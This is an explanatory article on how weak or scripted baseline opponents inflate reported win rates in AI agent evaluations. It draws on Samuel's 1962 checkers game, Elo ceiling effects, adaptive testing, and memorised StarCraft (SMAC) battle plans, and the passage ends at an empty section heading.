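# How weak baseline opponents inflate reported capability in agent evaluations

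## What a win rate says, and what it leaves out

Researchers often test an AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, by entering it in a contest such as a board game, a video game, a negotiation or a simulated attack on a computer network. They usually report a win rate, the share of contests the agent wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents. This baseline opponent can be a person, a group of people or a program, and the win rate depends on it as much as on the agent. A mediocre chess program will beat a beginner nearly every time, and readers who don't know or forget that the opponent was a beginner will overrate the program. Evaluators now face this problem in tests with much higher stakes, including tests of whether an AI system could do serious harm. A good early example is a game of checkers from 1962.

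### One game in 1962

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began work on a checkers program that looked several moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and adjusted its scoring rules with experience. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a history of what followed from the 1997 book *One Jump Ahead* by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who led the building of Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. In 1961 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the first anthology of AI research, asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel decided to challenge a strong player to get a game worth printing, and for reasons Schaeffer could not establish, he chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program beat Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* introduced as "a former Connecticut checkers champion,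 and one of the nation's foremost players".

Nealey's tournament record does not support the introduction. Schaeffer found that he was not a former state champion in 1962. He won the Connecticut title four years later, and no recognised master had ever won that event. He did not play in the US championship or the other premier tournaments, and he apparently got his reputation by beating local players. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007), which dates the match to 1963, calls him "a capable player", which is probably fair.

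The game was not very good. By Nealey's own account, the play before move 16 mostly followed published lines, so the later moves decided the game. At move 16 Nealey advanced the last man guarding his back row. In checkers a piece that reaches the far row becomes a king, which can move backwards as well as forwards, so this move gave the program a king and gained Nealey nothing in return. Chinook rates the position before that move as a draw, and it can find the forced loss by searching eleven single moves ahead. Nine moves later the program also blundered by weakening its own back row, which gave Nealey a way to draw, but he missed it and lost.

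Samuel annotated the program's blunder as the master stroke that made the win certain, and Nealey praised the machine for "a perfect ending without one misstep". According to Schaeffer, nobody had pointed out the mistake in print before he did. The opponent was too weak to punish the error, and the people who judged the game apparently didn't play well enough to see it. Samuel acknowledged his own weakness in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), where he described the programmer as "not a very good checker player".

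The program did worse from then on. A rematch with Nealey began the following year and ran for more than five months, with Nealey sending in his moves by postcard. In 1966 IBM helped sponsor the world championship match between Walter Hellman, the American defending champion, and Derek Oldbury of England, on condition that both of them also play some games against the program. Schaeffer gives these results:

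| Opponent | Date | Program's wins | Draws | Program's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nealey | 1962 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nealey (rematch by mail) | from 1963 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Hellman | 1966 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Oldbury | 1966 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Samuel's account of the Hellman match is a little different. He dates it to 1965 and reports that the program lost four games by mail and drew one that Hellman played hurriedly across the board. He adds that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten current versions of the program twice. It is unclear whether the two accounts of Hellman describe the same games, but he doesn't lose any in either. Samuel was open about these results, and the abstract of his paper describes the program as "still unable to outplay checker masters".

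The rematch was also useful to Samuel. L. W. Taylor, a checkers analyst, picked out the program's six poorest moves against Nealey, and Samuel replayed those positions with different scoring rules. Raising the number of terms in the scoring formula from fifteen to twenty changed nothing, but cutting it to ten produced distinctly better moves in two of the six positions. Samuel learned less from the published win because he misread its decisive moment.

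### How people came to think checkers was solved

The losses did little to correct the impression that the 1962 win had made. Schaeffer quotes Clark Whelton, who wrote in *Horizon* in 1978 that computers had long been unbeatable at checkers, and Thomas Hoover, who wrote in *Omni* in 1979 that they "became unbeatable in checkers several years ago". Yet Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, had compared his program with a newer one from Duke University and remarked that neither had yet beaten the very best human players.

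Because of this mistake, by the University of Alberta's account, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer ran into a member of Canada's main science funding agency and asked why it had rejected his request to fund AI research on checkers. The answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer had been turned down, so perhaps we should discount his story a little. Some of the magazine writers may also have been moved more by a general faith in computers than by anything Nealey did, but the funder did mention Samuel by name.

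Beating one man from Stamford is very far from solving checkers, which means working out how the game ends if neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007, with computations they had begun in 1989 on a game of about 500 billion billion possible positions. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and they produced a strategy that never loses from the starting position.

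The flattering description of Nealey has also lasted. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Arthur Lee Samuel* still credits the program with defeating the Connecticut state champion and "number-four-ranked player in the nation". IBM, which first promoted the match, has become more careful. Its *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a self-described "checkers master" and the program's later record against people "mixed".

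### Reading a win rate

Based on the 1962 game alone, the program's win rate against Nealey was 100 percent. According to IBM, the backgammon program TD-Gammon won 19 games and lost 19 at a World Cup of Backgammon event in 1992. Its win rate was 50 percent, yet it performed far better than any earlier backgammon program. We can't rank the two programs by comparing these percentages. They played different games, but the same problem arises within a single game whenever the opponents differ.

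A win rate also does not distinguish draws from losses. The checkers program's win rate was 0 percent both in the rematch with Nealey and against Hellman and Oldbury. Yet it drew five of its six games against Nealey and lost all eight against the other two. Counting a draw as half a win, as is common in board games, gives it 42 percent against Nealey and 0 percent against Hellman and Oldbury.

Then there is the question of who is in the average. Evaluators often combine results over an opponent pool, the set of opponents against which they compute a score or rating. If *w*ᵢ is the agent's win rate against opponent *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of its games that it plays against that opponent, the overall win rate is

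*W* = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ.

In the table above, the program won one of its seven games against Nealey and none of its eight against the two masters, so *W* is 1/15, or about 7 percent. Now suppose that Nealey had supplied nine-tenths of the games and the program had won at the same rate against each opponent. *W* would be 0.9 × 1/7, or about 13 percent, which is nearly double the original figure even though the program hasn't improved.

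A scripted opponent follows fixed, hand-written rules and does not learn, but it can still be strong. The Duke program that played Samuel's checkers program in 1977 was roughly of this type, although it also searched ahead. Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott built as much human knowledge of checkers into it as they could, and it computed every move afresh, even in positions that had come up before. It appeared to be ahead in both games when time ran out.

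Developers can also train an agent through self-play, in which it plays copies or earlier versions of itself. By IBM's account, Samuel's program played thousands of games this way before it met Nealey. Self-play can work very well, but a win over last week's version shows only that the agent has got better at beating that version, and both versions may play poorly. Samuel was aware of this limitation and wrote that his learning procedures had improved the program's play "in spite of the absence of absolute standards".

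By 1967 he had found a standard of sorts outside the program, in a library of about 250,000 positions from published games, mostly between masters. For each position he compared the program's ranking of the available moves with the move in the book. He let *L* be the number of moves that the program ranked below the book move and *H* the number that it ranked as high or higher, and computed

*C* = (*L* − *H*) / (*L* + *H*).

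A program that always ranked the book move strictly first would score 1. The older scoring method levelled off at 0.26 and a newer one reached 0.48, in a test where the program mostly looked only one move ahead. This measurement involves no opponent, so a weak one cannot inflate the score. But the book move may be wrong, or may be one of several good moves. The score also doesn't measure how the program would fare against a master who is trying to beat it, and Samuel did not treat it as if it did.

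That last sort of opponent is a capable adversary, with the skill, resources and motive to beat the agent and the freedom to adapt to it. Hellman, playing by mail with time to think, came close to being one. Samuel observed that the masters who had defeated the program all asked searching questions about it, while good players who failed to win usually seemed to hold it in awe and made little attempt to understand it. This is only his impression of a handful of players, and he may have the causation backwards, since stronger players may just be more curious. Still, it suggests that two opponents of similar skill could get quite different results against an agent, depending on how hard each looks for its weaknesses.

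### What inflation is

Inflation happens when someone treats a result that is true for the opponents tested as a claim about stronger ones. If *w*(*A*, *B*) is the win rate of agent *A* against opponent *B*, a test measures *w*(*A*, *B*), but the inflated claim is about *w*(*A*, *C*), where *C* is stronger than *B* and the test includes no games against *C*. For Samuel's program, *B* was Nealey. In IBM's billing, *C* was the country's foremost players; for the magazine writers, it was every human being; and for the funding official, it was perfect play.

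An inflated claim could turn out to be correct by luck. If Samuel's program had later beaten Hellman, the 1962 game would still have been poor evidence that it could beat him.

People sometimes confuse inflation with a false score, which can be corrected by checking the games again. The 1977 match nearly produced a false score. When the organisers stopped play, they believed that the Duke program had a possible win in both games, but Samuel reported that later analysis showed one of them might still lead to a draw. Recording "2–0 to Duke" that day would have risked claiming a result that the positions did not support.

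Samuel's program did beat Nealey, and a win over a weak opponent is useful information if the report also states how strong the opponent was. "Samuel's program beat a capable local player, once, in a game with blunders on both sides" would have misled nobody. The error was in generalising wrongly from the win, and checking the result would not have exposed it, because the result was correct. Looking at Nealey's tournament record or playing some games against Hellman would have. IBM also described Nealey falsely, which made the wrong generalisation much easier to make.

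Weak opposition can lead to inflated claims in several ways. When an agent wins almost every game, its score can hardly rise further, so a fairly good agent and a superb one look alike. Converting the scores into an Elo rating (a number fitted to game results) does not restore the missing information. An agent can also learn the habits of a predictable opponent without getting much better at the game. If the opponents are too few or too similar, the agent's average score does not reveal unfamiliar strategies that would beat it. An agent's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Handicaps make strong opponents weaker. Hellman won all four of his games by mail but only drew the one he hurried. For the 1977 match, Samuel cut his old program's thinking time to about 22 seconds a move; he had allowed it five minutes on a different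 computer. Sometimes there is no opposition at all, as when an agent attacks an undefended cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attack and defence.

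## Why near-perfect scores against weak opponents carry little information

Silver and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind tested two versions of their Go program, AlphaGo, against other Go programs. The version running on a single computer won 99.8 percent of its games, losing one out of about 500, and the version running on many computers won all 500 of its games. When the two versions played each other, the larger one won 77 percent of the time. Their records against other programs were too similar to show this difference in strength, since chance alone could easily account for one lost game.

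Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. To work out how much information evaluators lose, we need a model of how strength relates to results, usually the Elo rating system.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed his system for rating chess players. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

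*E* is the agent's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, it is the win rate. The gap *d* is the agent's rating minus the opponent's. The 10 and the 400 set the size of a rating point, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If two players have equal ratings, *d* is 0, 10^0 is 1, and each has an expected score of ½. A player who is 400 rating points ahead has an expected score of 10/11, or 91 percent.

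To get from a score to a gap, we can turn the formula round:

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) does the same conversion with a printed table based on a slightly different curve. The last column below comes from its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023).

| Score | Wins per loss | Gap by the formula | Gap in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | about 3 | 200 | 202 |
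| 95% | 19 | 512 | 470 |
| 99% | 99 | 798 | 677 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,200 | not listed |
| 100% | no losses | infinite | 800, by convention |

An agent needs to gain 200 Elo points to raise its expected score against an opponent from 50 to 76 percent, and 400 points to raise it from 99 to 99.9 percent. The formula that converts a score into a rating gap divides by zero at 100 percent. FIDE calls the gap for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and lists 800 in its table as a placeholder.

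Suppose a developer tests two agents, A and B, against a simple bot in a game without draws. A is truly 800 points stronger than the bot and B is 1,400 points stronger. For A, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so its expected score is 1/1.01, or 99.0 percent. For B, 10^(−1400/400) is about 0.0003, so its expected score is 99.97 percent.

Each agent plays the bot 100 times. A has about a 37 percent chance (0.9901^100) of winning all 100 games, and B has about a 97 percent chance. On average, B wins one more game than A, and they tie more than a third of the time.

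Yet B is 600 points stronger than A, so a single game between them would pick out the better agent about 97 percent of the time. The 200 games against the bot would give B the higher score only about 62 percent of the time, and the two would tie in nearly all other cases. A longer test would eventually separate them, because over 1,000 games A would lose about ten and B usually none.

### What a perfect record proves

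The developer doesn't know the true strengths, of course, and has to reason backwards from the results. If an agent's true win rate is *w*, it wins *n* games in a row with probability *w*ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any value of *w* that would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. The lowest value that survives is

*w* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 wins in 100 games this comes to 0.9705, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that the true win rate is above about 97 percent. By the Elo formula, that means a gap of at least 607 points. The same calculation for other perfect records gives:

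| Games, all won | Lowest plausible win rate | Smallest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −512 |
| 10 | 74% | 183 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1,009 |

The first row describes Samuel's checkers program in 1962. Taken alone, its win over Nealey shows only that the program was at most about 510 points weaker than he was.

After the first few games, a perfect record ten times as long raises the minimum by about 400 points, but no perfect record sets a maximum. A, B and an agent that never makes a mistake could all win 100 games out of 100, and the developer who sees only that result cannot tell them apart.

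The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, which they may not be when the opponent is a program. If the agent and the bot always make the same move in the same position, and every game starts from the same position, then all 100 games are identical and the first row of the table applies.

### Trusting the formula over long distances

All these gaps depend on the formula being right when scores are very lopsided, which is where it is hardest to check. The formula and FIDE's table agree to within two points at 76 percent, but an agent that wins 99 percent of its games against a bot is 798 points stronger by the formula and 677 by the table. More games against the same bot won't show which is right.

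Chess is a fairly good test of the curves, because players meet opponents of many different strengths. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) describes an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 that found the results did not follow the probabilities in the FIDE handbook. In March 2024, FIDE gave players rated below 2000 a one-time rating increase to bring results and probabilities back into line.

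Large rating gaps are especially hard to estimate from scores. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on 199 games from 2022 and early 2023, in which players rated 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5 percent. FIDE's table predicts 98 percent for the smallest of these gaps and 100 percent for any gap above 735 points. Under the Elo formula, a score of 96.5 percent implies a gap of 575 points, but every pair in the sample was more than 600 points apart. The games took place before FIDE raised the lower ratings, so some of the weaker players may have been better than their ratings, and grandmasters sometimes play below their usual strength.

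An agent that crashes and loses one game out of 100 can never score more than 99 percent. Under the Elo formula, it will never look more than about 800 points better than any bot, even if it plays perfectly in the other 99. So extrapolating from a lopsided score can also make an agent look weaker than it is.

A cap on the expected-score curve recently helped Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best chess players, gain rating points by beating much weaker players. After each game, FIDE changes a player's rating by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is 10 for elite players. Until October 2025, it treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. This capped *E* at 92 percent, so every win earned an elite player at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. Shortly before the rule changed, Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins over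 players rated as low as 1800. FIDE then dropped the cap for players rated above 2650 to stop what its chief executive called "farming."

The new rule may overcorrect. As Sonas points out, a grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 against very weak opponents would have gained five rating points under the old rule and will now lose five. He thinks a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably have matched real results better.

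Weak opponents can distort a ranking even if we know every win rate exactly. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give an example with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55 percent of its games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95 percent against player 3. Fitting Elo ratings to these results, with equal weight on each pairing, puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1. The ratings predict that player 2 will win 61 percent of its games against player 1, but it wins only 45 percent.

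The error arises because the Elo model assumes that rating gaps add up. If player 1 is slightly better than player 2, and player 2 is far better than player 3, the model predicts that player 1 will beat player 3 by even more than player 2 does. Player 1 doesn't, so the fit lowers its rating. An agent can therefore top a table by beating the weakest entrant by a wide margin while losing to the runner-up. This happens without any cycle in which each player beats the next, which would be a further problem for a single rating.

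### Putting opponents in between

The developer could fix most of this by using a stronger opponent. Suppose an opponent, C, is rated 1,100 points above the bot, halfway between A and B. A's expected score against C is 15 percent, and B's is 85 percent. A hundred games each against C would leave no real doubt about whether A or B is better.

A developer can also use a chain of such opponents to measure the whole distance from the bot to B. Suppose three intermediate opponents divide that distance into four steps of 350 points, and the developer plays 25 games at each step. The stronger side is expected to score about 88 percent at every step, so it will usually lose a few games. The standard error, a measure of the likely size of chance errors, is about 110 points for each step and 220 for the full 1,400. That is a rough estimate, but 100 games directly against the bot would usually end in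 a perfect record and give no estimate.

With the chain, the formula needs to be accurate only over 350 points, where its predictions are much easier to check. The method still assumes that the rating gaps can be added together, and chance errors accumulate as the chain gets longer. The formula also uses only differences, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. An outsider can therefore judge how good B is only if at least one opponent is an anchor, with a strength known from elsewhere.

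Evaluations that use tasks instead of opponents have the same problem. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by tying its difficulty scale to how long people take to complete each task.

### Which opponents tell agents apart

An opponent has high discriminating power if small differences in strength between agents lead to large differences in their scores against it. An agent that improves by 100 Elo points goes from 50 to 64 percent against an opponent that was its equal, but only from 99.0 to 99.4 percent against one that was already 800 points weaker.

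Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, but they also change so little with rating that each game provides less information. Under the Elo formula, the information that one game provides about an agent's rating is proportional to *E*(1 − *E*), where *E* is the agent's expected score. This is 0.25 for an even match, about 0.01 at 99 percent and about 0.001 at 99.9 percent. One even game provides as much information as about 25 games at 99 percent, or 250 at 99.9 percent.

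Exam designers worked on the same problem long before AI evaluators did, under the name of item response theory. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sets out a common version, in which the probability that someone of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

*p*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, and *a* controls how steeply the curve rises around *b*. If *c* is zero and *a* is the same for every question, this is the Elo formula in different units, with questions as the opponents. Hernández-Orallo stresses that discrimination is local. A question with a steep curve separates people whose ability is close to *b*, but the curve is almost flat for everyone else. A hard exam question is useless for comparing small children, and a bot that separates beginners well may be useless for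 comparing experts.

So a test should adapt to whoever is taking it, with harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Hernández-Orallo observed in 2016 that none of the AI benchmarks he had surveyed did this, but some now do. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate a coding agent's ability, choose the task it has closest to an even chance of solving (the one with the largest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success), and update the estimate after each result.

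They tried the method on 30 agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which a full run costs roughly $350 to $500. They started the method from a prediction of each agent's ability, based on how its language model and its scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools) had performed in other combinations. This prediction alone was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage over random choice disappeared after roughly 40 tasks, so adaptive testing seems most useful when evaluators can run only a few trials.

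In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to games between agents, rating 39 language models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. For each type of game, their scheduler starts every pair of models with the same quota of games and cuts a pair's quota once the results show with more than 95 percent confidence which model is better. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6 percent of their full quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5 percent. The models played 147,015 games instead of the 384,200 that full quotas would have required, which reduced the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

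Skipping lopsided games reduced accuracy only slightly in the one case where Plomecka and colleagues could check it on real games. They had complete results for an earlier chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games, and they replayed it with the scheduler choosing which games to count. The scheduler used 1,462 games and found the same top five as the full tournament in every run. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs found the right five in only 54.5 percent of runs. This tests whether the order is right, but an evaluator may care more about the size of a gap. They also caution that all their ratings depend on which models are in the pool.

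### Opponents that are too strong

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and choose an opponent that beats everyone. By the same mathematics with the signs reversed, an agent that loses 100 games out of 100 has a true win rate below about 3 percent. It is therefore at least 607 points behind its opponent, but the result sets no upper limit on the gap. A developer could improve such an agent by several hundred points and see no change in its score.

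Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against Hellman and Oldbury in 1966. By the same reckoning, if we treat the two masters as one opponent, those losses show only that its win rate against them was below about 31 percent, which makes it at least 137 rating points weaker. They were much better evidence than the win over Nealey that the program was not a master. But to tell whether next year's version was better, Samuel would have needed opponents that the program sometimes beat.

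Hernández-Orallo concluded that evaluators should check whether a set of opponents is hard enough and whether it separates the agents under test. In his example, 2,000 simple agents each played in 50 different teams of competitors. When the eight best of these agents supplied the competition, average rewards fell and the results spread over a wider range, so the harder opponents were also more informative.

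He admits that finding good opponents is difficult. Players that choose moves at random are usually very bad. Keeping old entrants in an annual competition allows comparisons between years, but developers may then tune their systems to beat those often weak programs. One of his suggestions is to generate opponents automatically and give them extra information or resources so that they play better.

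Miernik and Kowalski (2021), in *Evolving Evaluation Functions for Collectible Card Game AI*, compared weak and strong opponents as measures of skill. They expected problems with both, because agents might soon beat a weak opponent nearly every time and might never beat a strong one. Using a card game made for AI research, they evolved programs over 50 generations, favouring those with the highest win rate against one fixed opponent. This opponent was a simple scripted bot in some runs and a strong program from their earlier experiments in others. They tried both opponents with each of three program designs, then entered the evolved programs in a tournament with other programs, including four from a 2020 competition.

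| Design | Win rate against the weak bot | Tournament win rate | Win rate against the strong program | Tournament win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66% | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| Binary tree | 83% | 34% | 34% | 45% |
| General tree | 56% | 36% | 37% | 45% |

The first two columns show results for programs bred against the weak bot, and the last two for programs bred against the strong one. Scores against the weak bot were a poor predictor of tournament results. The design that beat it most heavily came last of the three in the tournament, where the bot itself won 43 percent of its games, nine percentage points more than that design. Scores against the strong program correctly identified the linear design as the best, and the other two were nearly level. All three designs also did better in the tournament after training against the strong program.

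Three designs are too few to prove much about rankings. The binary-tree programs had probably become good at beating one particular bot. A ceiling effect can't explain the problem here, because a win rate of 83 percent leaves plenty of room for a better agent to score higher.

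## Scripted opponents that can be learned by heart

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors forever. An agent that has learned to repeat paper, scissors, rock will win every round without looking at the bot's moves. If the bot started its cycle with scissors instead, the same agent would lose every round. Its 100 percent win rate against the original bot comes from memorizing that bot's sequence, not from skill at the game.

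A ceiling effect, where two agents both score close to the maximum, is a different problem. A long enough test against the same bot will separate those agents, but it won't correct the rock-paper-scissors agent's score, because every extra round draws on the same memorised cycle. An agent that has learned to beat one opponent also need not score near the maximum, as with the card-game programs that Miernik and Kowalski evolved against one simple bot.

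### How training picks up an opponent's habits

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that lead to reward. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, use a simple way of deciding which actions to favour. After many games, they estimate the value of taking action *a* in position *s* as

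*r*(*s*, *a*) = *N*(win) / *N*(all),

where *N*(all) is the number of times the agent took that action in that position, and *N*(win) counts only the times when it went on to win. The formula doesn't mention the opponent, but the result depends heavily on who it was. A move that gives away a piece will have a value close to 1 if the training opponent never takes the piece.

At first the agent plays almost at random and wins now and then. Training makes the moves from those wins more likely. A scripted opponent that always gives the same reply in the same position will lose to the same line of play again, so the estimated value of that line rises and the agent plays it more often. It tries other lines less and less, so it gets little practice in the positions they lead to. It may end up playing very well in a narrow set of positions and badly everywhere else. The training reward doesn't reflect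 this weakness, because the opponent never leaves the line.

An agent can exploit some of an opponent's habits even when no two games are the same. If the opponent always chases the nearest enemy, for example, the agent can learn to lead it around from any starting position. Researchers sometimes look for such weaknesses by training an adversarial policy to beat one fixed opponent, but the developers in this section mostly wanted agents that played well in general.

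### StarCraft battles won without watching

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that became very popular for testing teams of learning agents. It consists of short battles in the war game StarCraft II, without the game's economy. A separate agent controls each unit on the team and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army with hand-written rules. The win rate is the share of battles in which the agents destroy the whole enemy army before time runs out.

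Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a shared benchmark because most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. They also argued that cooperative tasks avoid one difficulty of evaluating agents in competitive games, choosing their opponents. But SMAC does have an opponent, the enemy army, which its designers treated as part of the environment and so chose once for everyone who used the benchmark.

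The benchmark's scripted enemy is quite simple. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a script stored with each map sends the enemy units towards the agents' starting point, and the units automatically attack the nearest agents they can see. In *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a lighter copy of the benchmark, enemy units follow a similar command to march towards a set location, attack any units they meet on the way, and guard the location once they reach it.

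By 2022, the best algorithms were winning almost every battle in most scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the battle the agents needed to see. They trained two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, in two ways. "Closed-loop" policies received the usual observations, while "open-loop" policies received only the agent's identity number and the time since the battle began, with no information about any unit's health or position.

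The open-loop policies weren't completely blind. Ellis and colleagues also gave them the list of actions available at each moment, and SMAC lets an agent attack only enemies within range, so the list shows when an enemy is close. Even so, these policies had to rely mainly on a memorised plan. The published win rates are curves on a graph, with no table of figures, but the pattern across scenarios is clear:

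| Scenario | Agents' army | Enemy army | Result for open-loop policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | high win rate, but well below closed-loop |
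| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | good with QMIX, failed with MAPPO |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | failed |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | failed |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | failed |

The last four were the only scenarios in which neither algorithm could learn a good open-loop policy. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues gave a new network only the time and trained it to predict QMIX's running estimates of how well a battle was going. For most of the battle, its error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate, so the battles evidently followed much the same course every time.

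Ellis and colleagues blame a lack of randomness in the whole benchmark, since each scenario always had the same armies in the same places, so the script is only partly responsible. But a memorised plan can work only if the enemy also does much the same thing each time. An enemy that sometimes waited or came from another direction would probably have defeated many of these plans on the same maps.

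### Changing the battle, then changing the enemy

SMACv2 varies each battle by drawing both armies at random from three unit types and changing the starting positions. Sometimes the two sides start opposite each other, and sometimes the enemies surround the agents. Each unit type also has its own sight and attack range, instead of one range for all. The open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map. The closed-loop policies won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, and very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

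SMACv2 was a big improvement because an agent can no longer replay a fixed sequence of moves. But the enemy is still the built-in AI, so an agent can still learn that the enemy always advances and attacks the nearest unit.

Later researchers changed the enemy's behaviour. Deng and colleagues let users write new enemy scripts and mix them at random. They also added a test against scripts that agents hadn't seen in training, and found that learned policies transferred poorly. *SLICR* (2026) replaces the scripts with teams of trained agents, but freezes these teams before using them as opponents, so they can't adapt either.

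The most detailed results come from *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026), which used a faster reimplementation of SMAC. MAPPO and QMIX won nearly every battle against the default enemy, but their win rates collapsed when Kim and colleagues changed its strategy. This is direct evidence that the near-perfect scores depended partly on knowledge of one script.

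The obvious remedy is to train against more opponents, so Kim and colleagues wrote 63 enemy strategies and combined them with three starting distances. They trained agents on some of these combinations and tested them on others. The table gives average win rates over five scenarios for MAPPO and their own method, LEICA, which rewards agents for actions likely to influence what the enemy does next.

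| Combinations in training | Held-out combinations | MAPPO, familiar | MAPPO, unfamiliar | LEICA, familiar | LEICA, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 76% | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 5 | 54% | 20% | 76% | 55% |
| 30 | 10 | 54% | 17% | 64% | 34% |

With 30 combinations in training, MAPPO still won three times as often against familiar enemies as against unfamiliar ones. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each uses different held-out combinations, and some of the drop may come from the change in distance. But 30 variations on a script were not enough to teach these agents to fight in general. The same doubt would apply to a language-model agent graded by the highest built-in StarCraft II difficulty level it could beat, unless it also played people or unfamiliar bots.

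### Practising against an imitation

Sometimes a developer can't practise against the real opponent and has only recordings of its games. A natural approach is to train a model to imitate the recordings, then train an agent against that model. *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) showed how this goes wrong.

The first example is a maze in which two players race to collect a prize. The first to reach any prize wins its value, and the other loses the same amount. The learner can head for prizes worth 1, 16 or 256, with longer corridors leading to larger prizes, and its opponent can head for 4 or 64. In the recordings, the learner's side always heads for 256 and the opponent always responds by taking 64, so an imitation of the opponent trained on them heads for 64 whatever the learner does. Against the imitation, the learner finds that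 it can reach the 16 first, and it scores 16. But the real opponent reacts to where the learner is going. When the learner heads for 16, the opponent takes the short corridor to its own 4 and gets there first, so the learner scores −4 when it could safely have scored 1.

Wu and colleagues call such a flaw a "fake weakness" because it exists only in the imitation. They found the same problem in Google Football, a simulated football game, using five recorded passages of play for each opponent. In a scenario with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, the agents quickly learned to score against the imitation, but they did much worse against the real target. The agents' results also fell on average across the four scenarios tested.

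The imitation was still useful for practice. Agents trained against it won about 55 percent of the time against the real targets, averaged over the four scenarios and the five targets in each, compared with 48 percent for agents trained by self-play without recordings. But reporting the score against the imitation as the score against the target would be a mistake.

To address this, Wu and colleagues also kept training the imitation, rewarding it for beating the agent and penalising it for departing from the recorded behaviour. The imitation became a harder practice opponent with fewer false weaknesses, so the agents scored lower in training than before. But they won about 72 percent of the time against the real targets, and on average they did better than their training scores predicted.

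### From random play to tree search

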